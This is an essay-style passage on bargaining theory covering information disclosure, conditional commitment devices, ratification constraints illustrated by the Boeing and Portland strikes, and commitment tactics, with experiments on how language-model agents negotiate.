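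In the screening example, however, the union makes all the demands. A firm to which the labour is worth 0.4 waits through half the contract, pays a wage of 0.30 and keeps 0.05. If it proved that the labour was worth 0.4, the union would demand just under 0.4 and the firm would keep almost nothing. It therefore stays silent, even though proof would show that the labour is worth less to it than to the average firm. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses the general case, in which the side that learns the facts then sets terms that leave the other side only the minimum it would accept. In some equilibria, the informed side ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

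Language models also exploit information that the other side lacks. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which all the agents knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. Giving only the buyers the exact values and costs lowered the sellers' share of the gains with all four models tested, and giving them only to the sellers raised it.

Disclosure can also do harm outside the bargain. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which two countries are close to war over territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is country 2's weak point. Country 1 would attack if it knew the weak point, but it won't attack blindly, because it would lose more from a miss than it would gain from a hit. If a hit gains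 3 and a miss loses 4, for example, a blind attack loses 0.5 on average.

A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspection that would prove its strength. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it offers too little territory, and the two go to war.

### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each side disclose only if the other has committed not to exploit what it learns. Each country hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program. The device takes the other country's device as input and determines what to reveal and what to do afterwards.

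Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device will leave the weak point alone and offer a split that reflects the strength the inspectors find. Country 1's device does both, provided that country 2's device admits the inspectors. The countries submit their devices at the same time. If both countries submit these devices, the inspection goes ahead, they divide the territory and neither attacks. If country 1 submits any other device, country 2's device refuses the inspectors and adopts the policy that keeps country 1's payoff as low as possible.

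Agents that can prove what they know can reach many more agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium if each player expects to do at least as well as it could if the others punished it and withheld their private information. Efficient outcomes that meet this condition can be equilibria even in cases where the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would otherwise rule them out.

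That theorem applies when each side can misreport its value. Any procedure must then give both sides an incentive to be honest, and providing that incentive causes the lost sales. Françoise Forges showed in 2013 that commitments alone don't remove the need for this incentive, but verified disclosure does. In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller with values between 0 and 1, their devices could reveal both values and complete the sale at the midpoint whenever the buyer's was higher. This would save all of the 44% of worthwhile sales that would otherwise fall through.

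The theorem shows only that efficient agreements are possible. Many wasteful outcomes are also equilibria, and two agents whose devices enforce different fair splits will punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build programs that cooperate with a wider range of counterparts by simulating them, but this makes the programs slightly exploitable.

The scheme also requires extensive verification. Each side must be sure that the code it has seen is the code that will act, and that the disclosed facts are true. It must understand the other's commitments, which may be impossible if they are encoded in the weights of a separately trained network. Reading an agent's code must also not reveal its secrets before the conditions are met, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where they inspect each other and report only their devices' decisions. If a copy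 tries to send out anything that the other side's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency and commitment ability that the scheme requires.

### A sealed box for inventions

An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but an investor who has seen it can use it without paying, so the inventor shows nothing. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes solving this problem with existing hardware. Both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it is running. The inventor's agent reveals the invention there. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

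Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. The agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. Without the box, the inventor would get 40.

The protection is limited because the companies that run the hardware might steal the secret. The scheme can divide the secret among several of them. Suppose three companies would have to collude to steal it, each has a 50% chance of being detected, and one detection would expose all three and cost each of them $1 million. All three would escape detection only one time in eight, so theft would be profitable only if the secret were worth more than $21 million.

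The agents must also believe that their environment is secure. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how this belief affects disclosure, using ten models in 2,000 runs. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions, and another model scored how much the agent disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average score was 0.30 when the prompt described an unprotected environment and 0.45 when it described a protected one. A certificate confirming the protection raised the score only to 0.47, while a failed certificate cut it to 0.09.

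All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but their responses to a successful one varied. Disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 0.57 to 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The certificates were simulated, and a model may withhold information for reasons other than doubts about security. Still, conditional disclosure would achieve little between agents that share less after receiving proof that sharing is safe.

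### Full information and failed trades

Even if both sides know everything, they may still fail to agree. In the main auction experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, three buyers and three sellers could each trade at most one item. Ten models took part, with copies of the same model playing all six roles in each of 30 markets. Every agent submitted one price, without talking to the others or seeing their prices. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

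In one condition, the agents knew only how the buyers' values ranked and how the sellers' costs ranked. In another, they knew every value and cost exactly, which lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% of the possible maximum to 64.1%, Grok 4.7 from 97.4% to 62.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 97% to 78%. Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than two percentage points, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better with the exact figures.

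The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains, but trades failed because of the prices. With exact figures, sellers on all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten bid further below their values. For example, a seller with a cost of 40 may ask for 80 if it knows the buyer would pay 90, while the buyer, knowing the seller's cost, may bid 50. They then lose a trade worth 50 in total. An agent that doesn't know the other side's exact limit is probably more cautious.

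This result is compatible with DiGiovanni and Clifton's argument, in which agents commit to how they will use information before they receive it. The auction lacked the conditions that are supposed to make disclosure safe. The experimenters put everyone's figures into the prompts, so the agents couldn't withhold a figure until the others had committed to a fair price. The agents also couldn't commit to trading at the midpoint.

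This result counts against the last step of the optimistic argument, that fully informed agents have nothing left to dispute. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 90, they can trade at any price in between, and knowing both numbers doesn't tell them which to choose. It is even an equilibrium for the seller to ask 90 and the buyer to bid 40, like the incompatible final demands in the wage example. The models ran at low reasoning effort in small markets, so the size of the losses may not carry over to other settings. But having the exact figures also reduced the gains in all six pairings of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tried, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

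The same information did less harm when agents could answer each other. In bargaining over a single item, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93% with a limit of four messages, and Grok 4.7's from 80% to 100% with a limit of six. But the terms were often lopsided. When only one offer was possible, a GPT-5.1 seller took 97% of the gains if it made the offer and less than 1% if it received it. Most of the deals still went through, even though each side knew exactly how little the other would accept.

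Knowing each other's exact values can also help agents find a good deal. When two agents bartered ten kinds of goods, this knowledge raised the total gains for nine of the ten models. For GPT-5.1, the gains rose from 64% to 80% of the maximum.

### How language models bargain when one side has a secret

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) kept the buyer's information about demand private and compared language models with a theoretical benchmark. A seller with costs of 30 a unit negotiated a quantity and a payment with a buyer who would resell the goods at 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. They alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and their prompts stated how much each round of delay would reduce each side's payoff.

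The study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The results below come from the 2,160 in which a model bargained with a copy of itself under the main rules. The benchmark is an equilibrium in which each side draws the correct conclusions from the other's offers.

| | Language models | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
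| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible surplus, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models almost always reached a deal, but they took more than twice as long as they should have. How much this matters depends on how much of the surplus is lost in each round. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so losing a third of the surplus would be realistic only if something slow, such as a manager's approval, came between rounds.

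Private information affected how the models bargained. In an average negotiation, buyers with low demand tried to signal it in 65% of their turns, while buyers with high demand tried to signal theirs in 22%. Buyers with high demand pretended to have low demand in 14% of their turns, while buyers with low demand pretended to have high demand in only 1%. The theory predicts both patterns.

The delay, however, doesn't match the theoretical benchmark, in which a negotiation goes to a second round only when the seller opens and demand is low. The models took 2.97 rounds when the buyer opened and 2.99 when the seller did, and only slightly longer with low demand than with high. Most of the extra rounds therefore seem to come from something other than the buyer's private knowledge of demand. Liang and Xu describe the stronger models as searching for a good contract by proposing and rejecting terms,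 whereas in equilibrium they would work it out at the start. The study didn't include negotiations in which the seller also knew the demand, so it can't measure how much of the delay the buyer's private knowledge caused.

### Which kinds of private information AI agents could eliminate

An agent can most easily prove a fact in a record that a third party can vouch for, such as a bank balance, the stock in a warehouse or a signed offer from a competitor. It can show just as readily that a forecast is the one its software made, if the other side can rerun that software. It could also prove what its instructions are if hardware can certify which ones it is following and the principal can't overrule it.

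Some secrets, such as an invention or a military weak point, are dangerous to reveal, but this problem seems solvable if a sealed box can hold the secret and the agents trust it. Revealing a firm's true profits is less dangerous, but the union could use them to demand more. The firm's agent has good reason to prove its profits only if the union's agent has already committed to a way of dividing the gains.

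No agent can prove what its principal has never told it, such as how long the workers would stay on strike or whether the directors would close the plant rather than give in. While no one can read a model's preferences from its weights, an agent that wants to know how stubborn its opponent is will have to make an offer and see how long the opponent refuses it.

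## Ratification: when the negotiator cannot accept alone

The stubbornness of someone outside a negotiation often decides its outcome. A negotiator faces a ratification constraint when such a person must approve a deal before it binds. Most American unions require a vote of the members before a contract binds them, even if their leaders have signed it. The Senate can refuse a treaty that the president has negotiated, and a manager can refuse a price that a purchasing agent has agreed to.

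A commitment tactic is something a negotiator chooses to do to get better terms. Union members usually vote on contracts because the union's rules require it, even when the leaders would rather sign without a vote. The vote becomes a tactic if the leaders persuade the members to require a two-thirds majority so that the firm has to offer more.

Ratification can also cause trouble without any private information, when both sides know exactly what the approver will accept. In practice they often don't know, which adds another difficulty. A firm that hides its profits knows what they are, but a union leader may not know what 30,000 members will vote for, so she couldn't prove it to the firm even if she wanted to.

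### Two-level games

The standard account of ratification comes from diplomacy. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a negotiator as playing at two tables, one with the foreign counterpart and one with the people at home who must approve the result. He calls the set of agreements they would approve the win-set. They can only vote yes or no, since any amendment would reopen the talks, so each voter compares the deal with no deal, not with a better deal she can imagine. Voters who would lose little from a breakdown approve fewer deals. For example, Putnam says workers in two-income families should be more willing to strike than sole breadwinners.

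The two sides can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina negotiated several tentative agreements, but domestic opposition in one country or the other defeated each one.

Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep its word but can't get the deal approved. Involuntary defection was the main worry at the 1978 Bonn summit, where Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices and the other leaders wondered whether he could. The two can look alike from outside, and a negotiator who has changed his mind may blame his legislature.

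### Does a strict approver help the negotiator?

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator may gain from a "manifest inability to make concessions". Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

Suppose a firm and a union have 100 to divide. The firm gets 40 if there is no deal, and the union's leader would personally sign for anything above 30. If they split the surplus equally, the union gets 45. Now suppose the union's members must also approve the deal, and everyone knows the minimum they will accept. A minimum of 40 changes nothing, because 45 already satisfies it. If the minimum is 55, the union gets 55, and the firm agrees because the 45 it keeps is still more than 40. If the minimum is 65, the firm would keep only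 35, so it refuses, and the members' strictness leaves the union with none of the gains from a deal.

In this version the members matter only if they would rather have no deal than the 45. In *Strategic Ratification* (2007), Humphreys shows that they can matter even if they prefer every possible deal to none, as long as they can reject one offer and wait for the next. In one of his examples, two negotiators take turns making offers, and the approver receives some part, however small, of one negotiator's share. Suppose the firm and the union leader each value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. If the leader can accept alone, the leader gets 47% of the total when the firm makes the offer. If the leader also needs the approval of members who value that dollar at 95 cents, the leader gets 66%, because the firm now has to satisfy people who are more willing to wait.

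An approver who gets nothing under either side's offer has no reason to block one, so requiring approval makes no difference in that case. In another of Humphreys's examples, requiring approval hurts both negotiators, who are very impatient and agree on a second issue on which the approver wants the opposite. One of them gives way on that issue to get the deal passed, and their payoffs fall from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. Humphreys regards such cases as exceptions that arise only when the negotiators are very impatient and something at stake is hard to divide. Everyone in his model has full information, and in the equilibrium he studies the first offer always passes.

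*International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) models negotiations in which both negotiators need someone else's approval. A negotiator with a strict approver still does better than if neither side had an approver, as long as the other side's approver is lenient or moderate. But if the two sides are unsure about each other's constraints, the result can be the opposite of what Schelling predicted. In one equilibrium, the two sides agree late and both do worse than if neither had needed approval.

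### A contract that fails half the time

There is still 100 to divide, and the firm still gets 40 without a deal. The firm now doesn't know the members' minimum, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 60. The firm makes one offer and the members vote. A deal is always possible, because even members who insist on 60 leave the firm its 40.

If the firm offers w, the members accept with probability (w − 30)/30, and the firm then gains 60 − w compared with having no deal. Its expected gain is

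(60 − w)(w − 30)/30,

which is largest at w = 45. The firm therefore does best with an offer that the members vote down half the time. An offer of 60 would always pass, but it would leave the firm no better off than a breakdown. Failed votes destroy a quarter of the surplus on average.

If the firm knew the members' minimum, it would offer that amount or slightly more, and the vote would pass. Putnam likewise notes in a footnote that negotiators who were certain of the win-sets would never propose a deal that the voters would reject. So all the breakdowns in this example come from uncertainty, and there would be exactly as many if the firm were bargaining with a single worker who kept his minimum secret.

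When both sides' minimums are known, ratification can prevent a deal only if no deal meets both sides' constraints. Suppose the members need 55 and the firm's board has a rule against any contract that leaves the firm less than 50. Together they need 105, but there is only 100 to divide, so no offer can pass. The board's rule is wasteful, because the firm gets only 40 without a contract and would gain from one that left it 45. If the firm really got 50 without a contract, there would be no surplus to lose.

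Suppose instead that the firm can make a second and final offer if the first is rejected, but only after a strike that uses up half the contract. Its best plan is to offer 46.5 and then 51. Members whose minimum is below 42 accept the first offer, and those between 42 and 51 hold out for the second. Members with a minimum of 44, for example, vote down 46.5 even though it is more than they need, because they expect the firm to raise it. The first vote now fails 60% of the time, rather than 50% with a single offer. Putnam leaves such tactical voting out of his analysis, but he suggests that it may explain Senator Lodge's opposition to the Versailles Treaty in 1919.

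### Why union members reject what their leaders sign

Economists had put ratification into a theory of strikes long before this. In 1969, Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson proposed that union members often expect a bigger raise than their leaders know the firm will pay. As Chun and colleagues summarise the model, the leaders first try to talk the members down. If that fails, they would rather allow a strike than sign a contract that might split the union and lead to their removal. The strike shocks the members and uses up their savings, which lowers the smallest raise they will accept. Once that has fallen far enough, the leaders sign.

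In the earlier example of the 100-week contract, suppose the members demand 0.70 of the plant's weekly $1 million when the old contract expires, and each week of striking lowers their demand by 0.01 until it reaches 0.60. If the firm pays 0.70 at once, it keeps $30 million over the contract. If it waits ten weeks and pays 0.60, it keeps $38 million, including what its managers earn during the strike. The firm therefore prefers the strike, even though it knows exactly how the members will behave.

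As before, the members end up with 58 when they could have had 60 by accepting 0.60 on the first day. Members who foresaw their own retreat would have accepted. Ashenfelter and Johnson assume that the members' demand falls and let only the firm plan ahead, so Chun and colleagues conclude that the model avoids the Hicks paradox without solving it. Olofsgård (2010), in *Union Leaders as Experts*, adds that the model never explains why the leaders can't tell the members what they know.

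Ashenfelter and Johnson's data confirmed the model's predictions that strikes would be rarer when unemployment was high and when real wages had been rising. Later studies mostly found the same. But Cramton and Tracy's model also predicts the effect of real wages, without assuming any conflict between members and leaders, so these findings don't show that ratification is the cause.

Olofsgård's own model explains why the members act as they do. It starts from a 1984 British law that required secret ballots before strikes and in union leadership elections. The Conservative government expected moderate members to restrain militant leaders, but Britain still had around 200 stoppages a year for most of the 1990s.

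In the model, the members elect a leader and the firm makes an offer. Only the firm and the leader know what an arbitrator would award. The leader recommends accepting or rejecting the offer, and the members decide. If they reject it, a costly dispute follows and the arbitrator sets the wage.

If the leader's interests match those of the median member, the members always follow the leader's advice and there is no dispute. They can do better with a more militant leader, who minds a strike less and will endorse only a higher offer, so the firm has to pay more to get the endorsement. But a leader who rejects nearly everything gives the members no information, and they start to ignore the advice. Electing a militant leader is therefore a commitment tactic within a ratification system, and it works best when the leader is somewhat readier to strike than most members but not an extremist. If the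 firm also has private information about how much a dispute would cost it, some offers will be too low and strikes will follow, even though there is always a deal that both sides would prefer to a strike.

### Boeing, 2024

In the autumn of 2024, 33,000 Boeing machinists went on strike after rejecting a deal that their own union's leaders had recommended. The deal, announced on 8 September, offered a 25% raise over four years. The union had asked for 40% over three years and the return of a pension plan that Boeing had frozen a decade earlier. The union's local president, Jon Holden, wrote to the members that he couldn't guarantee a strike would win more (Rose, 2024, *Boeing machinists, including some in Portland, go on strike after rejecting contract*).

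| Vote | Raise over four years | Union leaders' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 25% | Recommended | 94.6% against |
| 23 October | 35% | Did not endorse | 64% against |
| 4 November | 38% | Endorsed | 59% in favour |

At the first vote, 96% also voted to strike, far above the two-thirds the union's rules required, according to Fortune (2024). The strike began the next day. Boeing then made what it called its best and final offer and released it directly to the press. Michigan Public's *Boeing machinists reject latest proposal, and a bruising six-week strike continues* (2024) reports that the union refused to hold a vote on it. The contract that ended the strike also included a $12,000 bonus but not the pension.

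The strike lasted 53 days. Bank of America analysts estimated that it cost Boeing about $50 million a day (Koenig, Wasson and Schoenbaum, 2024, *Boeing factory strike ends as union workers vote to accept contract*), or roughly $2.7 billion in total. A machinist on the average pay of $75,608 lost about $11,000, but the extra 13 percentage points are worth almost $10,000 a year to that machinist by the end of the contract. The members therefore probably gained by voting no, although both sides would have done better if they had agreed to the November terms in September.

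Uncertainty about the members explains only part of this. It may explain why the two sides signed on the Sunday, but by Monday both expected the offer to fail. Holden predicted that the members would reject it, in an interview for The Seattle Times' *Boeing Machinists union chief expects members will reject deal, strike*, and a Boeing manager was already listing engineers who could do the machinists' work. Boeing still had three days to improve the offer.

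I suspect Boeing held firm because a better offer before the vote would have taught the members that anger gets them more money. The company certainly knew that members suspected it of holding back. On the Tuesday, its chief operating officer wrote to employees that Boeing "did not hold back with an eye on a second vote", according to Reuters. The members couldn't check this, and Boeing later raised its offer by half. That doesn't prove the letter false, since weeks without production may have changed what Boeing was willing to pay.

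Ashenfelter and Johnson's account fits the opening of this strike well, when the leaders knew what the firm would pay and the members expected more. It fits the rest less well because Boeing moved further on wages than the members did, although the members gave up the pension. Between the last two votes, support rose from 36% to 59% for an offer that was only slightly better. By then the members had gone seven weeks without pay, and the leaders were warning that the next offer might be worse (Rose, 2024, *Boeing machinists approve contract, bringing an end to a bruising seven-week strike*). We can't tell from the votes which of these mattered more.

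### Rejected contracts since then

A 2025 strike at Boeing's military aircraft plants around St. Louis came close to testing what happens when uncertainty about ratification disappears, and the dispute over terms continued. About seven weeks in, the 3,200 strikers approved a contract that their own union had drafted and sent it to Boeing (IAM Union, *IAM District 837 Members Ratify Union-Proposed Settlement Offer*, 2025). Boeing now knew this contract would pass, but it did not sign, and one of its executives called the exercise a waste of time. The strike lasted another eight weeks, until the members accepted Boeing's fifth offer, with an average raise of 24% according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Union Accepts Contract Offer, Ending 102-Day Strike* (2025).

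Union members have rejected several large deals in 2026. In June, nurses in British Columbia voted 67% against an agreement covering 60,000 of them (The Canadian Press, *B.C. nurses vote 67 per cent to reject tentative deal*, 2026). In August, Boeing's engineers and technicians rejected an offer and authorised a strike. They approved a later offer on 1 October (KIRO 7, *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer*, 2026).

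The most recent case is in Portland, Oregon, where 800 city employees have been on strike since 9 November. Their union and the city reached a tentative agreement early on 1 December. It included a 3% cost-of-living raise in the first year and a further 1% for workers below the top of their pay scale, according to OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026). The next day, 83% of those voting rejected it.

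In *CPPW members resoundingly reject City's tentative agreement* (2026), the City of Portland Professional Workers Union complained that the city had barely moved until the last night of talks, when it became clear that there had been more money all along. A late concession like this can backfire because, although it improves the offer, it also gives members a reason to think that another refusal would get them more.

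These cases can't show how often ratification fails, because newspapers rarely report contracts that pass easily. But Jacobin's *What to Do When Your Union Contract Is Voted Down* reports that at a meeting in December 2022, executives of several large American companies complained that union members were voting down tentative agreements, some more than once.

### AI agents whose deals need approval

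A company that lets an AI agent negotiate but leaves the final decision to a manager has created a ratification constraint. The agent has Holden's role, and the manager has that of the union's members. The agent can negotiate well and still bring back a deal that the manager refuses, because her instructions left out something she cares about or because she has changed her mind.

An AI agent can consult the person it represents before it agrees to anything, which is difficult for a union negotiating for 33,000 machinists. But that person may not know her own minimum until she sees a real offer.

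Faster negotiation may make rejection more common. In the example with two offers, a rejection used up half the contract. If the second offer comes quickly enough that a rejection uses up only 1%, the approver rejects the first offer 98% of the time, since she loses almost nothing by asking for more. These rejections do little harm unless every new offer has to wait a week for her attention or the other side walks away.

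Suppose the manager instead gives the agent a spending mandate, which lets it close deals up to a set limit without asking her. If the other side can verify the mandate, it knows that any deal within the limit will stand. The limit may also get the buyer better terms. Say an item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. An equal split gives a price of 60, but if the buyer's agent can't go above 50, the seller is better off accepting 50 than losing the sale. If the item costs the seller 55, however, the same limit prevents a trade with a total gain of 25 that the manager would have approved.

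Putnam gives an example of how a negotiator's instructions can rule out good deals even when nobody is trying to be tough. Suppose 45% of voters want deal A and would reject deal B. Another 45% want B and would reject A. The last 10% prefer B but would accept either. Each deal would pass with 55% of the vote. If the voters choose between the deals before the talks, B wins and they instruct their negotiator to insist on it. When the other side can accept only A, the talks fail, although A would have passed. A company whose departments settle on one position before briefing their agent runs the same risk.

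When agents work in chains, a deal needs more approvals. A purchasing agent may need the consent of a budget agent, which needs the consent of a human. Putnam describes a similar arrangement in trade talks with the European Community, where the member governments had to agree unanimously and each also had to satisfy its own parties at home. If each side has three approvers, and each independently approves 90% of the deals that reach it, only 53% of deals pass all six. Approvers built on the same model would probably agree with each other more often than independent ones, so the real loss should be smaller.

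An agent can't gain by claiming that its approver is strict unless it can prove the claim. In the single-offer example, every agent would announce a minimum of 60, so the firm would ignore the announcements and offer 45. Putnam notes that the other side can similarly pretend to doubt that a deal will be approved and ask for better terms to cover the risk.

If the union's agent could prove that its principal had signed a mandate and couldn't quickly change it, the union's share in the earlier example would rise from 45 to 55. The firm could do the same with a board that demands 65, which would leave the union with 35. If both sides do this, their demands add up to 120 out of 100, so no deal is possible. The union then gets 30 and the firm 40, less than either would have had by giving in to the other's demand. Both approvers' minimums are already public, so better information can't make a deal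 possible. One side would have to change its mandate, but the mandates were useful only because they couldn't be changed quickly.

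## Committing to a demand in advance

Instructions that nobody can change in time are one way to make a demand final. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes many others and explains why they work. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept anything above $15,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale. So at every such price, each would concede a little more rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Their preferences alone don't determine the final price.

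The buyer can settle the matter with a bet. He agrees to pay a third party $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. If the seller can see the bet and can't undo it, she has to choose between $16,000 and no sale, and she takes the $16,000. The buyer has gained by giving up options, which illustrates Schelling's point that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

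The bet makes it true that the buyer won't pay more than $16,000 for the house, which makes it easier to prove. If he only claimed that the house was worth $16,000 to him, he would be lying and would struggle to prove it. Better means of proof therefore make private information less likely to cause breakdown, but they also make commitment tactics stronger.

### Pledges, delegates and irreversible acts

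A public pledge puts a negotiator's reputation or job at stake. Schelling's example is a union that wants $2 an hour and expects an offer of $1.60. Its leaders persuade the members that the company can pay $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less. Here the leaders have deliberately made the members a strict approver, and would lose their jobs by settling for $1.60.

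A pledge works only if outsiders can see both the demand and the final terms. A firm facing a union's pledge may therefore ask for secret talks, and both sides may want secrecy if each fears the other's pledges. It is also easier to make a credible pledge about a principle than about a number. Few people would believe that a union will never go below $2.07½ when $2.02¼ is so close, but the union can stake its reputation on raises that match the cost of living.

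Delegates can make a demand final in two ways. The delegate may be unable to get new instructions, as when a board authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 and then cannot meet again for months. Or the delegate may have different incentives from the person it represents. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small claim more credibly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

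One side can commit itself through an act it can't reverse. If a driver speeds up until he can't stop, only the other driver can prevent the crash. A government can do something similar by posting a small force with no line of retreat. Schelling uses a phrase from accident law to describe this, saying that the committed side leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage.

Most of these devices have weaknesses. The seller of the house can offer the third party $200 to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. Since the third party would collect nothing from a sale at $16,000, he should take the $200, and the buyer is then no longer committed. A negotiator can also escape a pledge by reinterpreting a word in it, such as "productivity", and a clever opponent will supply him with the new interpretation. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations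 have no simple, general way to bind themselves.

Secure hardware may bring AI agents closer to having a commitment device. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses commitment devices built on the same hardware that could protect an inventor's secret. It also notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks that exploit the timing of a processor's memory use. The hardware could let an agent prove that it will forget certain information, including information it has not yet received. Schelling observed that a negotiator whom messages can't reach has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter him from making his own. An agent could deliberately gain this advantage by proving that it will forget any such news.

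### Demands, threats, promises and the commitment problem

"Commitment" can mean several things, and they affect breakdown differently. Suppose a firm and its workers divide 100 a year, with 60 for the workers and 40 for the firm. New machines would raise the total to 130, but once the machines were running, the firm could replace many of the workers and cut the wage bill to 45. The firm offers 75 if the workers help to install the machines. The workers don't believe the firm would keep paying 75, so they refuse, and the two sides miss out on an extra 30 a year.

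This is a commitment problem like the ones in Fearon's account of war. (Schelling uses the same phrase for the difficulty of making a threat believable.)

A binding promise solves this problem. If a court will enforce the contract, the workers get 75 and the firm gets 55. Schelling remarks that the "right" to be sued is valuable to a corporation because it lets the corporation borrow money and sign contracts. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but can't, because the prisoner has no way to make a binding promise to stay silent.

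A side that commits to a demand binds itself to refuse any division of the gain that gives it less than a set amount. The workers might bind themselves not to use the machines for less than 80, while the firm binds itself to keep at least 65. These demands total 145, but the gain is only 130, so the machines go unused. An agent that can prove it will go on paying 75 can use the same device to prove that it will never pay 76. The ability to bind oneself therefore solves the commitment problem but also makes commitments to demands more dangerous.

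A threat commits its maker to do harm that it would rather not do. The workers might threaten to wreck the firm's equipment unless they get 80, although they would lose their jobs if they did. They would have to carry out the threat only if it failed, and then both sides would like to cancel it. But they may disagree about how, because each way of cancelling it leads to different terms. Schelling advises dividing large threats into small steps. Recipients may not believe a donor who threatens to cut off all aid, but they will probably believe one who threatens to reduce it slightly after each misuse of funds.

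Promises differ from the other two in who may cancel them. The workers can release the firm from its promise to them without harm, but a commitment to a demand is useless if the opponent can cancel it. The buyer of the house therefore needed a third party.

### When both sides commit at once

Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. If two people there bargain face to face, the first to name a price wins. If they bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, and then they can't make a deal.

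Vincent Crawford formalized this idea in 1982. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes his model, in which two bargainers state their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each learns how much she would lose by backing down, but not how much her opponent would lose. She then sticks to her demand or accepts the other's offer. In the simpler version of the model, a bargainer who backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole prize is worth. Crawford found that equilibria without breakdown typically exist if the larger loss is likely. If it is unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown.

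Dutta's version of the model shows why breakdown is unavoidable when commitments are weak. Suppose 100 is at stake, both sides demand 50, and each has a 40% chance of being unable to back down. If one side demanded 75 instead, it would get nothing in the 16% of cases where neither side can back down, 75 when only its opponent can, 62.5 when both can, and 50 when only it can. That averages 52.5, which is more than 50, so demanding 50 each is not an equilibrium. In the equilibrium that Dutta constructs, both sides demand 70, the talks break down 16% of the time, and each side gets 42 on average. He proves that no equilibrium avoids breakdown if the chance of being unable to back down is below one half.

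A simpler example shows what happens as commitment becomes more reliable. A union and a firm have 100 to divide, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to try to commit. An attempt succeeds with probability q. If neither side is committed, they split the money equally. If only one is, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both are, they both get nothing.

When both sides try to commit, each gets 50(1 − q²) on average. If one side holds back while the other tries, it gets 20 with probability q and 50 otherwise, for an average of 50 − 30q. Trying is therefore better against a side that also tries whenever q is below 0.6. It is always better against a side that holds back, because it yields an average of 50 + 30q instead of 50. So when q is below 0.6, each side does best to try, whatever the other does. At q = 0.5, the talks break down 25% of the time and each side averages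 37.5, although both would have had 50 if neither had tried.

When q is above 0.6, each side does better to hold back if the other tries to commit. In two of the equilibria, one side tries to commit, the other yields, and the talks never break down. At q = 0.9, the side that tries gets 77 on average and the other gets 23. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side tries just often enough to end up committed 60% of the time, which leaves the other indifferent between trying and holding back. The talks then break down with probability 0.6², or 36%, for any q above 0.6.

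| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Average for each side if both try | Average for a side that holds back while the other tries | Breakdown in the symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45.5 | 41 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 35 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 32 | 32 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 23 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 | 36% |

A device that raises the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore makes breakdown four times as likely. Raising the rate above 0.6 does no further damage in this example, but it helps only if the two sides can tell which of them should yield. Two copies of the same model with similar instructions may have nothing to distinguish them.

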